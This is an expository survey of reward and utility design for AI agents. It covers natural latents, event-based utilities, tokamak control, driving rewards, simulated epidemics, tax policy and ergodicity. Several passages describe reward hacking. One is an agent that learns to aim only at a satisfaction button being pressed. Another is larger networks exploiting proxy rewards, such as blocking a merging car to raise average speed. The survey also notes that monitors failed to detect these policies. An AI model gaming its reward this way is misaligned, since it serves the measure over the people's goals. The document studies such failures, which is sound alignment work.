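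Behaviour doesn't reveal these values either. If a villager's choices never affect a stranger on another continent, they give no evidence of how much he values the stranger's happiness. This is true even if the villager is perfectly rational, so it adds to the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with irrational agents.

The machine must therefore plan either with the villagers' model, which contains their mistakes about the world, or with its own model, in which the things they value may be undefined.

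Training a machine on enough human writing could solve much of the translation problem, if its concept of "happy" matches people's in unfamiliar cases as well as ordinary ones. But a machine can learn the concept perfectly without having happiness as its goal. If its reward comes from a button that the villagers press when they are satisfied, it may learn exactly what they want and still aim only to get the button pressed.

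### Do different minds share concepts?

Wentworth hopes that different minds in the same environment will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. For instance, examining one tree gives information about other trees across the Earth, so even an alien would have a reason to recognise trees. If human values refer to concepts like this, a machine's model of the world should contain counterparts to those concepts.

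Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a counterpart must exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows the variable, one set of observations gives no further information about the other.
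- Redundancy: either set of observations is enough to determine the variable.

Suppose the village surveys its fish stock in spring and autumn, and Alice's variable is whether the stock is healthy or collapsed. If each survey reveals the stock's condition, and the surveys have nothing else in common, her variable is a natural latent. Bob might instead track the number of fish in each age group. If his numbers also explain everything the two surveys have in common, someone could work out from them whether the stock is healthy, because both surveys contain that information.

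Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use either the spring or the autumn survey as his variable, because each trivially explains what the two share. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each survey determines her variable.

The theorem still holds approximately when there are errors. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly and each season's evidence leaves ε (epsilon) bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about it. In the table, the surveys' errors are independent, and the stock is equally likely to be healthy or collapsed, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit.

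| Evidence in each season | Uncertainty left by one season (bits) | Limit on uncertainty left by Bob's variable (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One survey, wrong 10% of the time | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| One survey, wrong 1% of the time | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Nine surveys, each wrong 10% of the time | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The theorem guarantees almost nothing with one unreliable survey per season. Pooling nine surveys makes the guarantee strong, which is why Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations.

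One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable region of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one region give almost no information about a distant one. This offers an answer to de Blanc's physics example. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about those regions and accounts for what they have in common, it must approximately determine the temperature, even if it doesn't include atoms.

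The theorem requires both agents to make the same predictions, which is restrictive because an agent usually replaces its model after the old one makes a wrong prediction. The theorem applies only to the parts of the world that the old model got right. In the corridor, the two models disagree about how many steps it takes to get from one end to the other.

Nearly identical predictions are not always enough either, as Wentworth reported in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose Alice thinks that two random records, each a million bits long, are unrelated, while Bob thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that one is a copy of the other. They expect the same thing in 99.9% of cases. But under Bob's model the records share about 1,000 bits of information on average, while under Alice's they share none.

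The 2025 theorem uses deterministic latents, whose values each set of observations determines. Stochastic latents are looser and allow some noise. The announcement of *Natural Latents* reported a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, which would make the theorem apply more widely. A step in that proof was invalid, and a new proof appeared about a year later.

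Things people value may also fail the theorem's conditions. For example, a friend may hide her disappointment from everyone and mention it only in her diary. Her disappointment can't be determined from her conversations, so it isn't redundant between them and the diary. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that another model will contain it.

Wentworth and Lorell cite several signs that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a few examples, which suggests that they have already singled out the likely meanings. Researchers have found human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks, and separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found stable categories in the language models BERT and ELMo. Some matched familiar human categories, such as whether a name refers to a person, but others, such as a distinction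 between large and small numbers, did not match the standard labels.

This evidence is suggestive, but language models learn from human writing, so they might share human concepts even if those concepts aren't natural for every mind. Correct answers are also weak evidence of shared concepts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that exams designed for people are valid tests of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise it can pass with a misunderstanding that no person would have. On the mathematical side, *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that work on natural latents has too few worked examples and connects them only loosely to the mathematics.

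### Utilities on events instead of worlds

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an essay by Abram Demski, questions whether utilities should start from complete physical states at all. Demski prefers the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It assigns probabilities and utilities to events, meaning propositions that the agent can consider, such as "the cod stock is healthy". Tables, fish and quarks then have equal standing, and the agent never needs a list of complete worlds. If events A and B can't both happen, their utilities must satisfy

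$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Suppose the village gives a healthy cod stock a utility of 8. Biologists then discover that "cod" covers two species, and that a healthy stock is equally likely to consist mainly of either. The utilities of these two events must average 8, but they could be 8 and 8, or 12 and 4. The village can therefore keep its old judgement, but it still has to decide how much it values each species. The framework doesn't require utility to be defined on a fixed set of physical states, but it doesn't provide a way to translate old utilities into new terms.

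Demski also uses events to handle goals that no computer can evaluate over complete histories. In his example, pressing a button on any day earns 10, and never pressing it earns −10. A program that checks an endless history day by day can never confirm that the button stays unpressed. This goal violates continuity, like the earlier example of the agent that can always gain by waiting to cash in.

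The agent can instead keep a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance of never pressing, a 25% chance of pressing on the first day, 12.5% on the second, and so on. The expected utility is 0 at first, about −3.3 after one day without a press and about −7.8 after three. Pressing the button immediately gives a utility of 10, so the agent presses it immediately.

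A review posted below *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* objects that this doesn't always work. Suppose a random computer program is running, and someone presses the button when, and only when, the program halts. A computer can calculate the chance of a press on any given day, but not the exact chance that a press ever happens. The reviewer also says the essay only hints at how to handle changing ontologies, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how observations change their utilities. The review mentions infra-Bayesian physicalism as an alternative that keeps utility functions but replaces ordinary expected values. Demski replied that he had combined several separate points into a false dichotomy to illustrate them.

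### When some hypotheses stop predicting

An agent's model can also be incomplete in a simpler way, by making no prediction about part of the future. AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned earlier, combines the predictions of all the programs that might describe its environment. Some of these programs stop after a few steps, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. The agent's probabilities for what happens next can therefore add up to less than 1.

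Earlier researchers often treated the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter propose treating it as ignorance. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations and uses the lowest expected utility. The mathematical tool for this is the Choquet integral.

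The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives 2, but each risky action has a 50% chance of ending the predictions before its reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on.

| Policy | Missing probability means death | Missing probability means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
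| Always risky | 0.67 | 1.33 |

If the predictions end because the agent dies, it earns nothing more, so the safe policy is better. If they end because a hypothesis is incomplete, the agent still earns at least 1 per step, since 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, and the risky policy is better. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the risky policy would be worth 0.67 under either interpretation.

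Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to death, but they say that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. The continuity condition in their framework also keeps utility bounded, which prevents a separate problem. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) shows that an unbounded utility function leaves such an agent with no defined expected utility for any policy, under assumptions he considers mostly plausible. For instance, if the nth hypothesis has probability 1/2ⁿ and predicts a utility of 2ⁿ, each hypothesis adds 1 to the sum, which grows without limit.

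This work shows how an agent can assign utility to futures that its hypotheses leave unspecified, but it doesn't address the pointers problem. Its histories consist of actions and observations, so fresh cod still gets the same utility as ice under a layer of old cod if the two look the same throughout.

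## How have rewards worked for plasma, driving, epidemics and economies?

Designers who have to state a goal in measurable terms can learn from earlier attempts, the oldest of which predates computers. This section compares them by what the reward counted, what it left out, how people tested the result, and what went right or wrong.

### A forest managed for timber

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how officials in Prussia and Saxony began to manage forests scientifically in the late eighteenth century. The state wanted a steady income, so its foresters measured the volume of saleable wood. They drew up tables of how much wood a standard tree of a given size contained and used these to plan felling. Over time they changed the forest to fit the tables, clearing the undergrowth and planting Norway spruce of the same age in rows.

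The measure left out the firewood, fodder, mushrooms and game that villagers took from the old forest, and the insects, fungi and mixed leaf litter that kept the soil fertile. The first crop of spruce grew very well, partly because it drew on soil the old forest had built up. The harm took about a century to become clear. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who estimated that production fell by 20 to 30% after two or three generations of pure spruce. Storms and pests also did more damage in the uniform stands.

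Discounting could have made this loss look negligible even to a forester who foresaw it. Suppose each harvest takes 80 years and would be worth 100, and the interest rate is 3%. Losing a quarter of the second harvest, 160 years away, lowers the plan's present value by only 0.22.

Plochmann's figure doesn't isolate the harm done by managing forests for timber. Villagers also took nutrients from the soil by raking up needles and leaves for animal bedding, and a 1996 study edited by Heinrich Spiecker found that forests in many parts of Europe were growing faster than before. Grazing and felling had already damaged many German forests, and the plantations restored tree cover. The historian Joachim Radkau has questioned whether the wood shortage that officials used to justify the new methods was as severe as they claimed. Foresters themselves recognised the weaknesses of single-species planting,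 and Karl Gayer was promoting mixed forests by the 1880s.

### Holding a plasma in shape

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Researchers hope to generate electricity from fusion in such plasmas. To keep the plasma in place, a controller must adjust the voltages of many magnetic coils thousands of times a second.

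In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network to control all 19 coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. An operator chose targets for each experiment, and the reward measured how closely the plasma matched them.

| Reward term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Plasma current | Difference from the target current |
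| Boundary | Distance between the plasma's edge and a set of target points |
| Elongation and triangularity | How tall and how triangular the plasma's cross-section is, compared with the target |
| X-points | Distance from target positions where the magnetic field in the cross-section is zero |
| Undesirable states | Penalties for states such as coil currents near zero, which could make the power supplies stick |
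| Termination | A large negative reward for breaking an operating limit |

Different experiments used different terms. The designers converted each error to a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores into one number. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give a formula for this step:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

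Here $x_i$ is the score for one term, $w_i$ is its weight, and α (alpha) controls how much the worst term dominates. Suppose the score is 0.9 for the current and 0.3 for the shape, with equal weights. If α is 0, the reward is the average, 0.6. If α is −5, the reward is about 0.33, so the agent gains little by improving the current and neglecting the shape. A Markov reward can express this rule because the rule combines scores within each step.

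Degrave and colleagues did not include fusion energy in the reward because their experiment aimed to control the plasma's current and shape. Omitting stability was harmless when they rewarded only position and current, because the agent chose a less elongated plasma that avoided a vertical instability.

The researchers trained the network in a simulator and ran it on TCV without further adjustment. In the main test, they aimed to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the boundary within 2 cm. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 cm, though their method of reconstructing the boundary is accurate to only about 1 cm. In a harder experiment, which moved two X-points towards each other, the typical position error was 3.7 cm. Some quantities also stayed slightly off target.

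Measurable targets made this possible. The real machine's 34 wire loops and 38 magnetic probes don't measure the plasma's boundary directly, but their readings depend on it. In the simulator, the reward could use the exact boundary. The network learned to act on the sensor readings alone, so the machine didn't need to calculate the reward during the experiment.

The simulator was good enough even though it did not model how heating changes the distribution of pressure and current inside the plasma. Degrave and colleagues instead varied uncertain properties, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, between training runs, so the policy had to work across a range of conditions. They also used penalties to keep the agent out of states that the simulator represented poorly.

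A reward can also have the right target but be hard to learn from. In the original reward, the boundary score was 0.1 at an error of 5 cm and reached its maximum at 0.5 cm, so there was no incentive to reduce the error further. Tracey and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which the score was 0.1 at 2.5 cm and reached its maximum only at zero error. On a simple task in simulation, this cut the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm.

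On a harder task that required moving X-points, using a similarly strict reward from the start of training raised the X-point error from 0.67 to 1.20 cm. The agent rarely got close enough to the target to learn what would improve its score. Training with the original reward and then switching to the strict one reduced the error to 0.29 cm, while extra training without the switch reduced it only to 0.54 cm. Tracey and colleagues call reward design "an art", and their results show why researchers who have proved that a suitable reward exists still have to work out which one to train with.

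Later work moved beyond fixed plasma shapes. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, rewarded high plasma pressure while a learned model kept the predicted risk of instability below a threshold. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, studied how to shut a plasma down safely, which is difficult to simulate. They combined physics with data from 311 experiments, only five of which were in the high-performance conditions most relevant to a reactor.

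Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained one policy to follow changing shapes even when some sensors fail. They used 120 shapes from past experiments on another tokamak, DIII-D, and hid 30% of the magnetic sensors at random in each training run. In simulation, the policy's average error on a shape it had not seen was 2.01 cm. They also ran the policy on the real machine but report only qualitative results from that test.

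### The implied price of a crash

Driving rewards have to balance many outcomes, such as speed, comfort and the risk of injury. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues audited rewards from 19 papers, studying 10 of them in detail. They developed eight checks for reward functions. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

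| Check | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Does the reward give hints about how to drive, without a guarantee that they are safe? | A bonus for staying in the centre of the lane discourages moving away from a pedestrian |
| Does it rank outcomes as people do? | A crash should rank below staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | The car sets out although a crash is likely |
| Does it leave a loophole? | The car circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly |
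| Is an outcome missing? | Nothing penalises harsh braking that frightens passengers |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | Collision penalties and repair costs both include damage to the car |
| Did the designer tune it by trial and error? | The weights suit one learning program but may fail with another |
| Is the description incomplete? | A paper omits the discount factor or the rule for ending a trip |

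At least 13 of the 19 rewards included hints about how to drive. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards used trial and error.

Knox and colleagues were able to compare crashing halfway to a destination with leaving the car parked under nine rewards, and seven gave the crash a higher return. In the reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress added 1 and total collision damage subtracted 0.00002. Including a few smaller terms, crashing after 500 metres returned 501, while staying parked returned 0. Completing the full kilometre returned 1,003, so the agent still had a reason to avoid crashes, but it had no reason to refuse a dangerous trip.

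Crashing scored lower than parking under the other two rewards, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much crash risk each one allowed. One reward, from a 2018 paper by David Isele and colleagues about crossing a junction, gave −0.01 per 0.2-second time step, −10 for a crash and 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing took about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returned 0.8. A crash halfway across returned −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second time limit returned −1.

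If p is the probability of success, setting off and waiting have equal expected returns when

$$0.8p - 10.1(1-p) = -1$$

This gives p = 0.835, or about 5.06 successful crossings for every crash. Adding the half-crossing that ends in the crash and multiplying by a crossing length of 0.02 km gives 0.11 km per crash. An agent that maximises this reward would drive rather than wait even if it crashed once every 110 metres.

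The more cautious of the two rewards allowed a crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. To match even those drivers' level of safety, the junction reward would need a crash penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. A suitable penalty therefore exists, but an agent that started with it might learn only never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably safe driving policy, or with a smaller penalty that rises to its full value as the agent improves.

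These numbers show that a designer can tune weights until the driving looks acceptable without knowing what trade-off the weights imply. They don't describe how cars on public roads behave, because the papers described research prototypes. The calculations also depend on assumed distances and speeds, and one of the rewards was for a racing game.

Even progress towards the destination is hard to define. If the reward is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Most passengers would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose expressing all effects in money, which would at least make the trade-offs explicit. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020.

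Recent driving rewards vary widely. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists terms for comfort, speed, safe gaps and predicted time to collision, and a bonus for each time step without a crash, which a parked car would also collect. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the reward is 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If parking earned 0 and these were the only rewards, driving would have a higher expected reward than parking as long as the chance of hitting a pedestrian was below 62.5%. The system also penalizes the risk of harm separately, so its safety doesn't depend on this reward alone.

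*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) evaluates driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. It multiplies progress by factors for qualities such as comfort and lane position, and replaces the whole return with −5 if the car crashes or strays too far off the road. Within one stretch, a parked car scores higher than one that crashes, because a car that makes no progress earns about 0. Over a long trip, the reward for progress before a crash could still exceed the penalty.

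Other researchers deliberately vary the trade-off. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask (2026) trains simulated drivers against one another, with a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint and a randomly chosen weight on collisions. With a weight of 0.5, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 1 from the reward, which cancels out four waypoints. The weights vary so that the simulator contains different kinds of driver and no single weight has to represent good driving.

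### More capable agents in simulated traffic and epidemics

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when agents get better at maximising a faulty reward. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained agents on each proxy, then scored the agents on a separate reward that they treated as the true one.

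| Kind of error | Meaning | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong importance | It penalises acceleration too little |
| Ontological | The proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same goal | It rewards average speed instead of short journeys |
| Scope | The proxy measures the goal over too small an area or period | It monitors speed only near the place where roads merge |

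In one experiment, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway among simulated human drivers. The goal was short journeys, but the agent was trained with a proxy reward, the cars' average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so the motorway traffic didn't have to slow down.

For example, suppose 20 cars are on a 3 km stretch of motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 cars average 25 metres per second and finish in 120 seconds. If it stays put, the other 20 drive at 30 metres per second and finish in 100 seconds. Staying put raises the average speed, counting the stopped car, from 25 to 28.6 metres per second. But it also makes the average journey longer if the stopped car takes more than 520 seconds to finish, including its wait.

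With five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases, it fell abruptly as a new kind of behaviour appeared, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Tests on smaller networks would have given little warning of this. In some tasks, longer training, finer control or better information also lowered the true reward. The proxy and the true reward usually rose and fell together across an agent's runs, so a strong correlation was not enough to make a proxy safe.

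The epidemic simulator used data from Austin, Texas. Each day, the agent saw test results and could tighten, relax or maintain restrictions on a five-level scale. The proxy reward included health and economic costs but omitted the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues classed this as a failure because people might resist strict rules before they could see many infections.

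Whether it was a failure depends on how much political resistance should count. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would prefer the larger network's policy. The insulin result is similarly debatable. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the patient's expected cost. An emergency visit was priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. A patient who could afford the insulin might consider this better treatment rather than a failure.

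Pan and colleagues wrote the faulty proxies themselves, so five out of nine does not estimate how often real rewards fail. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each of the three detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues reused the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators to test a way of preventing such failures. They penalised policies for reaching situations that differed from those a trusted policy reached. This preserved the true reward better than the usual penalty for choosing different actions.

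### Taxes for simulated workers

In 2020, Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce introduced the AI Economist, a system that learns tax policy in a simulated economy. Workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. A planner sets income-tax rates, and the system divides the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn as well as the planner, so they can adapt to new taxes.

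The planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and runs from 0, when one person has everything, to 1, when everyone has the same. For N workers,

$$\text{objective} = \left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\right) \times \text{total income}$$

Suppose four workers each have 10 coins, so equality is 1 and the objective is 40. If one worker then gains 60 coins and the others stay the same, total income rises to 100 and equality falls to 0.4, so the objective is still 40. This is not a coincidence. For four people, the formula simplifies to

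$$2x_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_3 + 0x_4$$

where the incomes run from the lowest, $x_1$, to the highest, $x_4$. The formula gives no weight to the richest person's income except through the taxes it provides for others. It also omits how hard people work, although the simulated workers dislike effort. The product looks like a neutral compromise between two goals, but it contains a specific view about whose income matters.

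In simulation, the learned policy scored 16% higher on this objective than taxes based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. The workers learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes, but the planner still did better than the standard formulas.

The advantage did not clearly carry over to people. In simplified games with participants recruited online, the learned taxes achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as the Saez formula, but did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

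The main objection to the AI Economist is that its simulated workers can adjust to a policy only within the skills, preferences and actions its designers gave them. Real taxpayers can also move abroad, hire accountants or campaign for a different government. Such responses matter because, as the economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976, relationships estimated under one policy may change under another when people adjust. In 2025, Seth Karten and colleagues used language models to play workers with incomes and backgrounds based on US census data. These workers can behave in more varied ways, but the researchers still need evidence from people to know whether that behaviour is realistic.

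### A redistribution rule that people voted for

In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind instead used votes as the reward. Four players received unequal numbers of coins and chose how many to contribute to a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among them.

Suppose one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. Dividing it equally gives each player 6.4, so the richest loses 3.6. Dividing it in proportion to contributions gives the richest 16 and the others 3.2 each, which preserves the original inequality. Equal division also rewards free riders, because each extra coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 to that player.

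The researchers recorded how people played and voted, then trained simulated players to imitate them. A learning program searched for the redistribution rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. The rule it found took into account the share of their coins that people contributed, so a poor player who gave everything could receive more than a rich player who gave the same number of coins. Players who contributed only a small share received very little. After trying the rules, a majority of new human players preferred this one to equal division, to division by contribution and to a rule based only on the share contributed.

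The final vote by real people makes this stronger evidence than a gain in simulation would be. But the study used small groups and small stakes, and players could not form parties or lobby for another rule. The reward also does not measure how badly a rule treats the people who vote against it. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk of a tyranny of the majority.

In a 2025 study by Koster and colleagues, players shared a resource that could run out. Each player received part of it and chose how much to return, with interest. The learned policy for dividing the resource was more generous when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to players who kept too much. Players ended up with more in total, and shared it more equally, than under the simpler policies. The researchers then used the learned policy to design a rule they could explain, which players liked better.

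### Letting language models write rewards

Writing and testing reward functions takes experts a lot of time. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward functions as code. The system trains an agent with each function, measures how well the agent does the task, and asks the language model to improve the best function.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, extend this approach. They give copies of a language model different roles, such as trying unusual rewards or making small corrections, and keep the five best rewards found so far. Each later round generates 16 candidates. On six simulated robot tasks, the resulting agents averaged 2.49, on a scale where 0 is the score from rewarding only success and 1 is the score from a reward written by human experts. Eureka scored 1.46.

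Much of that average comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the human-written reward did poorly and the new one scored about 8.1. Without that task, the new method averages about 1.36. This is still an improvement, but it would be misleading to summarize the method as "two and a half times as good as human experts".

The system also needs a measure of success before it starts. Chang and colleagues choose among rewards using forward speed for a simulated four-legged robot and the rate of task completion for robotic hands. The language model therefore automates the work of making a known goal easier to learn, as in Tracey and colleagues' plasma experiments, but people still choose the goal. If forward speed were a poor measure of good walking, a better search would find rewards that increased speed further without improving the walking.

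Methods without language models also start from a reward that someone must supply. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designs rewards that speed up learning, are easy to interpret and preserve the best policy under that original reward. A village could use either approach to train an agent to meet a catch target, but it would still have to choose the target.

### What separated the successes from the failures

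| Case | What the reward counted | What it left out | How people tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce forest | Timber | Soil, wildlife and villagers' uses | Real forests, over a century | A good first crop, then declines on some sites |
| Plasma | Match to target current and shape | Energy output | Real experiments lasting a second or two | Errors within the researchers' aims |
| Driving | Mostly progress, speed and collisions | Often a realistic cost for crashes | Mostly simulators | Seven of nine rewards ranked a crash above parking |
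| Epidemic policy | Health and economic costs | Political cost | A simulator | Earlier restrictions than the true reward favoured |
| Taxes | Income and equality | Effort | A simulator, then games with people | A 16% gain in simulation, but no clear gain on the same measure with people |
| Redistribution | Votes | Harm to the minority | Games with new players | A majority over each standard rule |

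Whether the system is physical or social doesn't fully explain these results. Many driving rewards had obvious faults even though cars are physical, and the redistribution rule worked with people.

How well the rewards worked depended heavily on agreement about the goal. A tokamak operator can specify the plasma's shape, so its reward designers don't face Arrow's problem of combining conflicting preferences. Koster and colleagues let players vote on the outcome, though this settled the disagreement only by majority. Pan and colleagues' epidemic reward had no similar way to decide how much weight to give political resistance.

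How much harm an omission from the reward causes also depends on how much the agent can damage what was left out. Timber production used up soil fertility that the foresters' measure ignored, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on incomplete proxies. The plasma controller could have damaged equipment while improving the plasma's shape, but penalties and operating limits restricted what it could do.

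Fast tests on the real system let designers find what a reward function leaves out while they can still correct it. A plasma experiment takes a second or two, and engineers who see a power supply get stuck can add a penalty before the next experiment. A forester, by contrast, may wait 80 years for the result of one planting. Simulators help only if they predict how the real system will respond. This is harder with people because, as Hayek argued, much of what they know never reaches a central planner. Koster and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training on human behaviour and then testing the resulting rule on new people.

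Designers also need to test a reward's trade-offs on outcomes far from the agent's current behaviour. A small crash penalty can seem adequate during training, and a traffic proxy can work well until a larger network learns to stop a car from merging. Comparing the returns of a few extreme outcomes, as Knox and colleagues do, takes almost no effort and doesn't require a trained agent.

A national tax system meets few of these conditions. People disagree about its goals, its effects can take years to appear, and a government can't reset the economy after a failed experiment.

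## Do complex systems defeat any mathematical objective?

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, a biochemist who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that mathematics cannot adequately model complex systems such as the brain, the weather or a stock market. They conclude that artificial general intelligence, a machine that can cope with the world's problems about as well as people do, is impossible. If they are right, a village could write a perfect reward function for an agreed goal, but no machine would predict the village and its fishery well enough to pursue that goal in general.

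### The argument in six steps

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. They count a nuclear reactor as a logic system until it gets out of control. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the book's argument, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* restates it. The main steps are:

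1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
2. Complex systems are driven, evolving, context-dependent and non-ergodic.
3. Mathematics cannot model such systems adequately.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models.
5. A machine could have general intelligence only by emulating the human system.
6. General machine intelligence is therefore impossible.

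Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, explains that a model is adequate in Landgrebe and Smith's sense if its predictions are accurate enough for the task. A tide table is adequate for deciding when to leave harbour but not for steering through surf. To support their conclusion, Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to show that models fail at tasks that general intelligence requires.

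Simon also lists the seven properties that the book attributes to complex systems. The fishery examples are added here for illustration.

| Property | Meaning | Example in a fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Elements, interactions and boundaries change | A new predator arrives |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of element interact differently | Cod, buyers and skippers respond differently to a cold spring |
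| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act together | Gravity drives the tides while electromagnetic forces govern the water's chemistry |
| Non-ergodicity | Averaging over possible states doesn't predict the system's path | A collapsed stock stays collapsed, however well the average stock does |
| Drivenness | An energy supply keeps the system from settling into equilibrium | Sunlight feeds the plankton |
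| Context-dependence | The boundary with the environment keeps changing | Foreign boats join the fleet |
| Chaos | Small initial differences can become large | A slight change in a current carries young fish to another coast |

In 2024, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that having just one of these properties makes a system complex. That standard is very broad, because even a coin-tossing game can be non-ergodic.

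### A gamble that grows on average

A process is ergodic if the average over time along one path equals the average over many parallel paths. Landgrebe and Smith show how these averages can differ using a gamble from Ole Peters's *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019). Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, depending on a fair coin flip.

The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins half the time multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. Along one path, wealth therefore changes by a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. For players who start with 100 coins, the results are:

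| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Players who are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 25% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about 10²³ | almost 0 | 0.01% |

The average keeps rising because a shrinking group of very lucky players holds almost all the wealth.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) gave this gamble to a standard learning program, which chose what share of its wealth to stake. When the reward was the number of coins gained, the median wealth after 1,000 rounds was 0.00025 coins. When the reward was the change in the logarithm of wealth, the median was 5,645 coins. The best stake under the second reward is 25% of wealth, which makes wealth grow by about 0.6% a round along a single path.

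The gamble shows that maximising expected wealth can ruin almost every player, but maximising expected reward avoids this if the reward is logarithmic. As in Bowling and colleagues' construction, the reward at each step is the change in utility, which here is the logarithm of wealth. Economists have used this utility since Daniel Bernoulli proposed it in 1738. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* (2021) notes that Peters's criticism of economics prompted several replies, including one by Doctor and colleagues in *Nature Physics*.

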